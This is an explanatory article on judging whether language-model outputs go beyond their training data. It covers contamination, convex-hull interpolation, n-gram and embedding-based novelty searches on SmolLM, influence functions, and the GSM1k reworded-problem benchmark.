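# Judging whether a language model has gone beyond its training data and beyond human knowledge

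## What it means for a model to be inside or beyond its training data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a *token*) that might come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these by running the program on an enormous amount of existing text. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to respond to people.

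Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell where any one answer came from. A model that correctly explains how an enzyme works may be repeating a textbook almost word for word. It may be applying a standard line of reasoning to an enzyme that no text discusses. As of 2026, it may also be stating something that no biochemist knew. These answers look alike, but the difference matters to a student deciding whether to rely on the answer and to a scientist deciding whether there is anything to publish.

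### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token slightly likelier. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task. A human rater, another model or an answer-checking program scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts likelier. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mostly brings out those the model gained in pretraining. Training data also comes from outside the public internet. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists data from partners and data that users, human trainers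 and researchers provide or generate, alongside public web data.

The *training corpus* is everything a model is trained on, across all stages. The *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing was meant to enter the corpus. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written to meet European Union rules, gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date, four weeks before the model went on sale in the EU. A single date makes the cutoff look more exact than it is. OpenAI's datasets come from different periods, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also describes datasets with varying cutoff dates. An article published shortly before the cutoff may or may not be in the corpus, and it is fairly safe to assume an article is missing only if it was published well after the cutoff.

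*Coverage* is how much relevant material the corpus contains for a given question. It is high for photosynthesis and close to zero for the plumbing of a particular house. *Memorization* is reproducing stored training text or answers instead of working them out. *Contamination* means that the corpus contains test questions, their answers or close variants.

Memorization is better treated as a property of an answer than of a model, because the same model can memorize some answers and reach others by generalizing. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes familiar brainteasers that researchers rewrote to have much simpler solutions. Models often gave the old puzzle's answer anyway. But the essay also cites studies that trace which training documents influence a model's answers, and these suggest that models mostly solve reasoning problems with general procedures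 they have inferred. The essay suggests that the overfitting may be local, so that a model goes wrong on puzzles that closely resemble a famous one but uses the general procedure elsewhere.

### New to the model, new to humanity, new in method

People who argue over whether an AI result is "new" often mean different things by the word. Something is *new to the model* if it was absent from everything the model was trained on or given. It is *new to humanity* if no person knew it before the model produced it. A *new method* is an approach, rather than a result, with no close precedent.

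In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, however many others had it before. An idea is H-creative (H for historical) if it is P-creative and has also never occurred in history. Boden's 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, gives the example of schoolchildren who come up with ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years. This does not necessarily make the children less creative. Boden also specifies that an H-creative idea is one nobody has had before *so far as we know*, so a claim of historical novelty always depends on how well somebody searched. A model makes a *rediscovery* when it reaches a correct result without copying it and the result turns out to have been known already.

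An idea that is new in history is also new to the person who has it, but a language model can produce an idea that no human knows and that was still in its training data. OpenAI lists three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among the sources of synthetic (machine-written) training data for GPT-6 Astra. If one of them wrote a small, correct theorem that no mathematician knew into a training file that no human opened, GPT-6 Astra could reproduce the theorem from its training data. This is presumably rare, but it means that showing no human knew a result and showing the model did not copy it require separate evidence.

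Method is the least clear of the three. Boden describes creative work that combines familiar ideas, work that explores an accepted style of thinking, and work that transforms the style by changing one of its rules. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé changed a rule when he proposed that benzene is a ring, because the accepted view was that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. But Boden concedes that there is no clear border between exploration and transformation. Even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Boden adds that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration. So saying that an AI proof "only used known techniques" is a fair remark about its method, but not an argument against the novelty of its result.

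Arithmetic makes a good worked example. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, from 10,000 to 99,999, and therefore 90,000 × 90,000 = 8.1 billion ordered pairs of them. Take one pair:

48,317 × 62,904 = 3,039,332,568

That line is probably in no training corpus, because nobody has a reason to write the table out, although a developer could generate it with a few lines of code. A large corpus would have room for the whole table. At twenty tokens a line, it would take up 162 billion tokens, less than two percent of a corpus of ten trillion, and OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's text above ten trillion. The method of long multiplication appears throughout the corpus, in schoolbooks, homework forums and source code. A model that gets the product right has given an answer that is new to the model. The answer may also be new to humanity, but only in the sense that nobody happened to multiply those two numbers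 before, and no one would call that a discovery.

A model may also carry out a method incorrectly even when its training data covers that method densely. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include exact multi-digit arithmetic among the computations that a model is better off handing to a tool than attempting with its own parameters.

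| Answer | New to the model? | New to humanity? | New method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiling point of water | No | No | No |
| 48,317 × 62,904 | Probably | Possibly, but trivially | No |
| A theorem published after the cutoff, which the model derives unaided | Yes | No (a rediscovery) | Depends on the proof |
| An open problem solved with a standard technique | Yes | Yes | No |
| An old theorem proved by an unheard-of route | The proof is, the theorem is not | The proof is, the theorem is not | Yes |

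### Why "in distribution" has no sharp edge

Researchers have technical terms that seem to make the test cleaner. They treat the training corpus as a sample from an underlying probability distribution, the *training distribution*, and call an input *out of distribution* if it is unlike what that distribution would produce. This works well enough for an old-fashioned image classifier. If all the training pictures show cats or dogs, a picture of a horse is out of distribution.

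The horse is outside the training distribution because the list of categories is short and fixed. A model trained on the open web has no such list. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that models that handle both images and text have continuous, open-ended concepts, so the boundary between inside and outside becomes "ill-defined". They add that most of the leading models are closed, so outsiders cannot inspect the training distribution.

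Wang and colleagues offer a more precise definition. Each training stage *k* has its own distribution, and an input is out of distribution for that stage if its probability there falls below some threshold τₖ (or if it is unlikely there in some other specified sense). An oddly formatted request for code might then be in distribution for pretraining but out of distribution for fine-tuning, so the model would have the knowledge but fail to follow the instruction. The threshold is hard to choose for text. Any particular hundred-word paragraph is extremely improbable, however ordinary it is, so a cutoff on raw probability would exclude nearly all ordinary prose. To set a usable threshold, the researcher has to decide how to account for length and which differences between texts matter, and the data alone don't determine either choice.

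Researchers go to great lengths to get a clear case of an input outside a model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should therefore contain no spelling mistakes. Such a model has seen almost no typos. The paper then misspells a chosen share of the words in the input, with one typo per word, which puts the input out of distribution beyond reasonable dispute. This method wouldn't work on a model trained on the web, because web text is full of typos.

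A broad corpus also makes robustness harder to measure. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a wide mixture of training data helps by making many subjects more familiar to a model. But it adds that a model can look robust only because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

### Interpolation and extrapolation in high dimensions

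Sceptics often say that neural networks only *interpolate*, meaning that they fill in between their examples and cannot go beyond them. In the exact geometric version of this claim, each training example is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The *convex hull* of these points is the smallest region with no dents that contains them all (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins). A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

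On a line, interpolation is nearly guaranteed. After 99 random draws, the hundredth falls outside the hull only if it is the highest or lowest so far, which has a 2 in 100 chance. As the number of dimensions *d* grows, the new point eventually becomes more likely to fall outside than inside. It lies outside if it extends further than every existing point in even one direction, and the number of substantially different directions grows exponentially with *d*.

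Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) based their argument in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* on this. For points scattered evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, they give a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d samples. With fewer samples than that, a new point almost surely falls outside their convex hull when *d* is large. For *d* = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion samples.

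The sample needed for a new point to fall inside the hull is actually far larger. They cite a theorem from *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) about whether *every* point in the sample is a corner of the hull, which gives only a lower bound for the case of one new point. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reports the threshold for a new point. For a ball, it grows roughly as d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ at *d* = 100. For a cube of the same dimension, it is nearer 10³³. The threshold grows at least exponentially for both shapes, and no corpus will ever be large enough to reach it.

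Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers and kept a random subset of those numbers. Ninety percent of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures when they kept 10 numbers, but 1 percent did when they kept 30.

Lying outside the hull therefore cannot be a warning sign, because practically every input lies outside it, including the ones that networks handle well. In this sense, the claim that a model "only interpolates" is false. This does not mean that models reach far beyond what they have seen, since a photograph of a spaniel may lie just outside the hull and still be nearly identical to a thousand photographs in the training data.

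*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) supports this objection with experiments. A second network compressed the first network's internal activity to eight numbers, sometimes four, while preserving its accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training examples. Whether a network interpolates therefore depends on the space in which it is measured, which is a good reason to drop the question. A more useful finding doesn't depend on the hull. The closer a test image was to the training examples, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this effect was stronger in better networks. The experiments used small networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result may not carry over to language models. It still suggests looking at how close a question is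 to relevant training examples, which is roughly coverage, rather than whether it falls inside a boundary.

### What stands in the way of checking

Measuring how close an output is to the training data requires the training examples, which developers seldom publish. OpenAI's documentation names only one dataset among its ten trillion or more tokens of text, the public web archive Common Crawl, and describes the rest by type. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic's equivalent document by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that it too describes no individual dataset apart from Common Crawl, and gave it a C for transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers each year, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the topics companies are most opaque about. Searching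 the public web is a poor substitute for the training examples, because a fact that appears nowhere online could still be in the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both use private datasets, OpenAI pays professionals to write new material, and Anthropic's corpus includes physical texts that it acquired.

Even with an open corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model has seen a test problem, because the corpus may contain the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for exact copies of test problems and for *semantic duplicates*, training items that are worded differently but teach a model enough to solve the test problem. For example, one exercise in the programming benchmark MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and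 the corpus contains a different-looking function that does the same thing. In one percent of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, they found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

Their definition of contamination is broad enough to include a training item that poses a more general task than the test problem. In some of those cases, a reader could reasonably say that the model learned the method, which is the purpose of training, so the line between contamination and good coverage is a matter of judgement. Even so, a search for matching strings would have missed nearly all of this contamination, and it would also miss translations. Anthropic mentions Basque, Breton and Korean among its training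 languages, so an answer that no English text contains may still be in the corpus.

Synthetic data make it even harder to trace what a model has learned to its source. One model may restate a passage it learned from a book, and a later model may train on the restatement, with nothing to connect it to the book. Conversations with users can also become training data. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings, and Anthropic may train on chats if the user allows it. A scientist who discusses an unpublished idea with a chatbot could, in principle, later get the same idea back as an apparently original suggestion.

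The last obstacle arises after training. Many systems search the web while composing an answer, and developers insert their own text before the user's question. Simon Willison quotes from the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, which include a notice about export controls. The events postdate the training cutoff, and according to the instructions, the model knows of them only from that notice. A reader who saw only the model's answer could easily conclude that the cutoff was wrong. Something is therefore "new to the model" only if it was absent from both the training data and what the model was given when answering. An answer from a system with a search tool also shows little about what the model's parameters contain unless the search log comes with it.

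### Why novelty bears on trust

Suppose a model answers 950 out of 1,000 first-year chemistry questions correctly. If the next question comes from the same pool, 95 percent is a good estimate of its chances, give or take 1.5 percentage points. If the question comes from somewhere else, the estimate applies only to the extent that the new question resembles the old ones, and the score doesn't measure that resemblance. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that even large pretrained models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, and that the loss can be abrupt when the change is severe, such as a move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Wang and colleagues call such failures *silent* because the model gives a fluent wrong answer when it should have declined, with nothing in the wording to signal the error. False statements like these, presented as fact, are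 called *hallucinations*.

Contamination also makes the estimate less reliable, because some of the 950 may be recall. It can inflate scores even on questions that didn't leak. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were paraphrases of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores on held-back MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. When they trained more heavily on such paraphrases, accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this was a weak control because the model was close to guessing on that benchmark. A student who took the higher MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning would trust the model too much.

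Researchers could score the 1,000 chemistry questions only because someone already knew the answers. No answer key exists for a result that is new to humanity, and a model's track record, however good, is at most indirect evidence that the result is right. Confidence has to come from checking the result itself, and the effort this takes varies enormously. A reader can confirm the five-digit product on a calculator in a second, even if it is new, but a proposed drug may need years of trials.

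The available checks also depend on the kind of novelty. If an answer is new to the model but known to specialists, a student can look it up or ask a specialist. If the result is new but the method is standard, a specialist can't look up the answer but knows where arguments of that type usually go wrong and can check those steps first. If the method is also new, the specialist doesn't know where errors are likely and has to check every line.

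## SmolLM: searching a published corpus for what a model wrote

If a developer publishes a model's training corpus, anyone can search it for the model's answers. Hugging Face's SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models, have public pretraining corpora. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched these corpora for passages that resemble what the models wrote. They called an output novel if its closest match in the corpus was no closer than they would expect for independently written human text. They tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the commercial models of 2026.

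The method is easier to follow after the simpler one it was meant to improve on, which is to count repeated wording.

### Counting repeated word sequences

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, so "the cat sat" is a 3-gram. The *n-novelty* of a text is the share of its n-grams that don't appear in the corpus. N-novelty rises with *n*, because a long run can appear in the corpus only if every shorter run inside it does too.

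People also reuse phrases without copying, so a raw percentage means little. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAVEN, a set of tests that compares a model's text with human text from the model's test set. The tests were applied to four early models, including GPT-2. The models' text was much less novel than the human text in local structure, such as how individual words depend on each other, but as novel or more so in overall sentence structure. The models still sometimes copied heavily, in some cases passages of more than 1,000 words.

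Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, made a similar comparison with a much larger corpus, the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens. Their first human baseline was the Pile's validation set, which its makers had held back from training. But a quarter of the validation documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4 percent matched it exactly for all 1,000 tokens checked. Because of this contamination, the researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date. The table gives the share of n-grams that were new in each kind of text.

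| Length of run | Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile | Later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model repeated long runs more often than people did, but many of the repeats were software licences and standard code. One 64-token piece of the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Larger models wrote less novel text than smaller ones. Novelty also depended on how the program picked each token. When Merrill and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, which makes the program favour likely tokens more strongly, the share of new 10-grams fell from 93 to 71 percent.

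Searching a whole corpus for a phrase was once impractically slow. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) sped it up in *Infini-gram* with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a program can find them without reading the rest. The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens this way. Counting a phrase in one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

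*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, built on infini-gram, that lets ordinary users run this kind of search. The tool works with the OLMo models, whose training data is fully public, and highlights long, distinctive runs of text in an answer that appear word for word in the training data. For one of these models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training in about 4.5 seconds.

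In one OLMoTrace example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the data from the last stage of training. This standard calculation could appear in many unrelated solutions, so the match doesn't show that OLMo copied the solution. The OLMoTrace paper also warns users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer.

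### Why a paraphrase counts as new

Suppose the corpus consists of one sentence:

*Aspirin keeps blood platelets from sticking together for about a week.*

A model writes:

*For roughly seven days after a dose of aspirin, platelets do not clump.*

The second sentence contains twelve pairs of neighbouring words, none of which occurs in the first. Its 2-novelty is 100 percent, although all its information was already in the corpus. If the model had instead copied the first sentence and changed "week" to "minute", the claim would be new and false, but only one pair in ten would be new.

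The same thing happens with code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a run of matching tokens. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token pieces, which seldom contain a renamed variable, but much worse than a competing method on pieces longer than 15 tokens.

Unusual wording is also a poor guide to creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 judgements from expert writers on human and machine text. The writers were somewhat more likely to judge expressions creative if they had high n-gram novelty, but they judged only about 9 percent of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative.

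### The three stages of the SmolLM search

Davydov and colleagues searched by meaning instead. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, so the two true aspirin sentences should have similar embeddings despite their different wording.

In the first stage, retrieval, the researchers cut the corpora into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, computed an embedding for each and built an index for finding the nearest embeddings. The passages and indices take up about 20 terabytes, and computing the embeddings took roughly 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For each model output, the program retrieves the 100 passages with the most similar embeddings.

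The second stage reranks the 100 candidates. A single embedding summarizes 512 tokens only crudely, so the program cuts the output and the candidates into pieces of equal length and compares them again with ColBERTv2, a slower model that embeds each token separately. The researchers repeated this with pieces of 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500 tokens to see how far any resemblance extended. They also checked whether 100 candidates were enough. The passage ranked first after reranking had usually been among the first 20 retrieved, and rarely among the last ten, so a longer list would probably have changed little.

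The third stage is calibration. Suppose the aspirin paraphrase gets a similarity score of 0.80 with its closest match. The model may have restated that passage, or any sentence about aspirin might score that high. A researcher can check by scoring a sentence that a doctor wrote independently and the model never saw. If the doctor's sentence also gets 0.80, the model's sentence is no closer to the corpus than independent writing would be. If the doctor's sentence gets 0.50, the model's score is 60 percent higher, which suggests that the model's sentence draws on something in the corpus.

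Davydov and colleagues found that this matters in practice. Human text from outside the corpus should ideally show no match at all, but its scores varied with its length and subject. They therefore divide each piece's best score by its number of tokens, and divide the result by the average for comparable human text:

calibrated score = (model's best match ÷ tokens) / (average human best match ÷ tokens)

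A score of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as the human text. Lower scores mean more novelty. The researchers report the median over many pieces because a few extreme scores would distort an average.

### What the search found

The models' text resembled their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram counts suggest. When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the corpus than human text was, at every length up to 500 tokens. An n-gram count would have classed nearly all 500-token runs as new. The gap between model and human text mostly narrowed as the pieces got longer.

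However, the human text in this comparison came from 1,210 Reddit and scientific documents, and an unprompted model may write about subjects that its corpus covers more fully. In a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the models the first 1,000 tokens of a human document and compared their continuations with the human author's. SmolLM's continuations were about as novel as the human author's, and SmolLM2's were only slightly less novel. Much of the original gap may therefore come from differences in subject.

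The second finding is that novelty depends on the task. The researchers used GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and OpenRewriteEval (rewriting tasks). They kept only answers that passed an automatic check, because nonsense would also count as novel. Answers to the mathematics problems were about as close to the corpus as the reference solutions were, presumably because a short problem with one standard solution leaves little room for variety. On TruthfulQA, most models' answers were more novel than the reference answers.

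Some of these samples are tiny. The smaller instruction-tuned SmolLM contributed 15 correct mathematics answers, compared with 649 from the larger instruction-tuned SmolLM2. Individual scores are also unreliable. Two SmolLM2 models solved a problem about a car in nearly identical words, with the same two divisions, but one solution scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. The method can compare large sets of answers, but it can't show whether a particular answer is new.

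The third finding is that *instruction tuning*, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, makes outputs more novel. For SmolLM2 this held on all three tasks. But the search covered only the pretraining corpora. When asked "How many people are in your family?", the tuned model replied that as an AI it had no personal experiences. This reply scored 0.52, meaning it was about half as close to the corpus as the reference answer was. Davydov and colleagues suggest that replies like this are novel relative to pretraining because fine-tuning taught them explicitly, in which case they aren't new to the model. The study can't separate this effect from a real increase in original composition, so the third finding is the weakest.

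One of the study's main examples has another problem. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the tuned model answered that the gum can block the digestive system and that people should avoid swallowing it. The score was 49 percent below the human baseline, and the study counts the answer as correct. The reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system. A blockage may be possible in rare cases, but the model's answer repeats the popular worry that the question was written to test. The automatic check seems to have accepted a misleading answer, and the answer's difference from the reference helped it count as novel.

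To check the measure, one person compared 149 pairs of TruthfulQA answers without knowing which model wrote which. This person's judgments of which answer was more novel matched the scores in 83 percent of cases. When the researchers used a second set of reference answers, the tuned models still scored higher for novelty than the untuned ones, but the two tuned SmolLM2 models switched order. The broad comparisons seem fairly robust, but exact scores depend on which human text is used as the reference.

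### Does the model follow the corpus's statistics?

Searching for the nearest passage doesn't measure how often the corpus repeats something. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) counts how often pairs of related phrases from questions and answers appear in the same document. If "capital of Mongolia" appears in 1,000 documents and "Ulaanbaatar" appears in 800 of those, the answer's probability, estimated from the corpus, is 0.8.

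*Distributional memorization* is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the ones the model assigns. It is 1 if both sets of probabilities rank the answers in the same order, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. This is broader than ordinary memorization, because a model could follow the corpus's statistics without reproducing any stored text.

The correlation was strongest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 on one version of the measure and increased with model size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it was weaker and fell as models grew. The researchers found no significant correlation on translation or GSM8K. They concluded that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning.

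The result for facts is more convincing than the one for mathematics. The study's main models, the Pythia family, solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, and a model that cannot do the mathematics may show no correlation for that reason alone. The measure would still count this as generalization, because it counts any departure from the corpus's statistics, even one caused by mistakes.

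### Which documents changed the answer

None of these searches shows what a document contributed to an answer. Testing that directly would mean removing the document, retraining the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Retraining a large model for every document would take far too much computation, but an *influence function* estimates the result without retraining.

For example, a toy model might have only one parameter, the average of its training data. If the data are 2, 4, 6 and 8, it predicts 5. If someone deletes the 8 and retrains, the prediction falls to 4. An influence function estimates this new prediction from how fast the average would move if the 8 counted for slightly less, assuming that it keeps moving at that rate until the 8 counts for nothing. The estimate is 4.25, which is close to the true value of 4.

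For a language model, let *f* be the log-probability of the answer and *L* the model's prediction error on the document. The influence of the document on the answer is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

The gradient ∇L describes how the error on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇f describes how the answer's log-probability changes. The matrix *H* describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters. Its inverse converts ∇L into an estimate of how far the document would move the parameters. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

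For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to 300 million parameters until *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare how models recall facts with how they reason. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million documents from the pretraining data by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or a linear equation.

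The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one, possibly because the larger model's questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents.

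The documents that influenced answers to mathematical questions often demonstrated a procedure. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that calculates the slope of a line from two points. With the larger model, documents showing how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. Questions that looked similar to the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either, so shared wording doesn't explain the overlap among slope questions.

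One would expect this if the models had learned how to calculate a slope and applied it to new numbers. It also helps explain how a model can reach an answer that was never in its corpus. But the 5 million documents are only a small sample of the pretraining data, and the documents that mattered most for the mathematics could be rare ones outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and the questions were so easy. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. The questions were also much easier than research mathematics.

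### What other studies confirmed or questioned

Researchers disagree about how far to trust influence functions. Shortly before Ruis's study, Li, Zhao and colleagues found that they performed poorly in most of the settings tested (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues tested the method by removing the documents it ranked as most influential from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning, though not directly for pretraining.

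In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the entire 160-billion-token corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters to trace facts to training documents. An ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding documents that state a given fact. But one extra training step on a retrieved document raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points when the influence method chose the document, compared with 0.83 when the keyword search did.

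The documents that shape a factual answer often don't contain the fact. The model correctly completed a sentence about Alemayehu Shumye's death with Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked document was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. A reader who saw only the correct answer would probably assume the model knew the fact. Chang and colleagues also found that the influential documents stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, which brings their results closer to Ruis's.

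Later experiments with controlled training data mostly support the idea that models learn procedures, but suggest that training on a description of a procedure isn't enough. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) tests whether a model can run an invented program after training on the program's instructions. Training on the instructions alone did not give models a usable procedure. Qwen3-14B reached 37 percent accuracy on new programs after first training on other programs whose instructions came with examples of their behaviour. Models also learned better from code than from English descriptions, which fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for mathematics.

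*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning data, which Ruis's study left out. There too, difficult code examples strongly influenced mathematical reasoning. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), models fine-tuned on invented algorithms written only in Python could also use them in other programming languages. The models couldn't have learned these algorithms in pretraining, because they were invented for the study. This is probably the clearest evidence among these studies that a model can apply a learned procedure in a form it wasn't trained on.

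Procedures don't replace facts, though. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) finds that training a small controlled model on a mixture of single facts and worked reasoning can produce better results than training it on either alone. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the largest OLMo 2 model correctly answered more than 80 percent of multiple-choice questions about material in its corpus, and about 44 percent of those about later events. That gap overstates the effect of having the material in the corpus, because the researchers kept only the later-event questions that the models had failed when asked without answer options.

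### What a corpus search can't settle

A close match in wording or embedding doesn't show that two texts share an idea. The false aspirin sentence, with "minute" in place of "week", would probably also be close to the true one in an embedding search. A search can also miss a shared idea, because a theorem in geometry may be equivalent to a known result in algebra that shares none of its vocabulary. A mathematician could recognise the equivalence, but a search for similar passages might rank hundreds of irrelevant geometry texts above the algebraic one.

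Failing to find a match is weak evidence too. The embedding model may have missed a relevant passage, or the source may be in fine-tuning data that the index leaves out. The answer may combine several documents, none of which resembles the whole. It may also be nonsense. Davydov and colleagues read 50 unprompted texts from the larger untuned SmolLM2 and judged 8 to be incoherent. Even a perfect search of the corpus could only show that an answer was new to the model, not to humanity.

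OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle offer it for their own models. As long as their corpora stay private, outside researchers have to use indirect tests, such as rewording a familiar problem to see whether the model still solves it.

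## GSM8K: reworded problems and other tests when the training data is secret

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). The 1,319 test problems and their answers have been online for years, so any recent model may have trained on them. Outsiders can't search most companies' training data to find out, but they can compare a model's score on GSM8K with its score on similar problems it is unlikely to have seen. Researchers have made such problems by writing new ones and by changing details of the old ones.

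### GSM1k: writing a fresh set

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 candidate problems, and the researchers initially kept it private.

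The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. People shown five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because models that old solve very few problems of either kind.

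Some models did up to 8 percent worse on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorized it. But Phi-2, which did 6 percent worse, still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or no accuracy.

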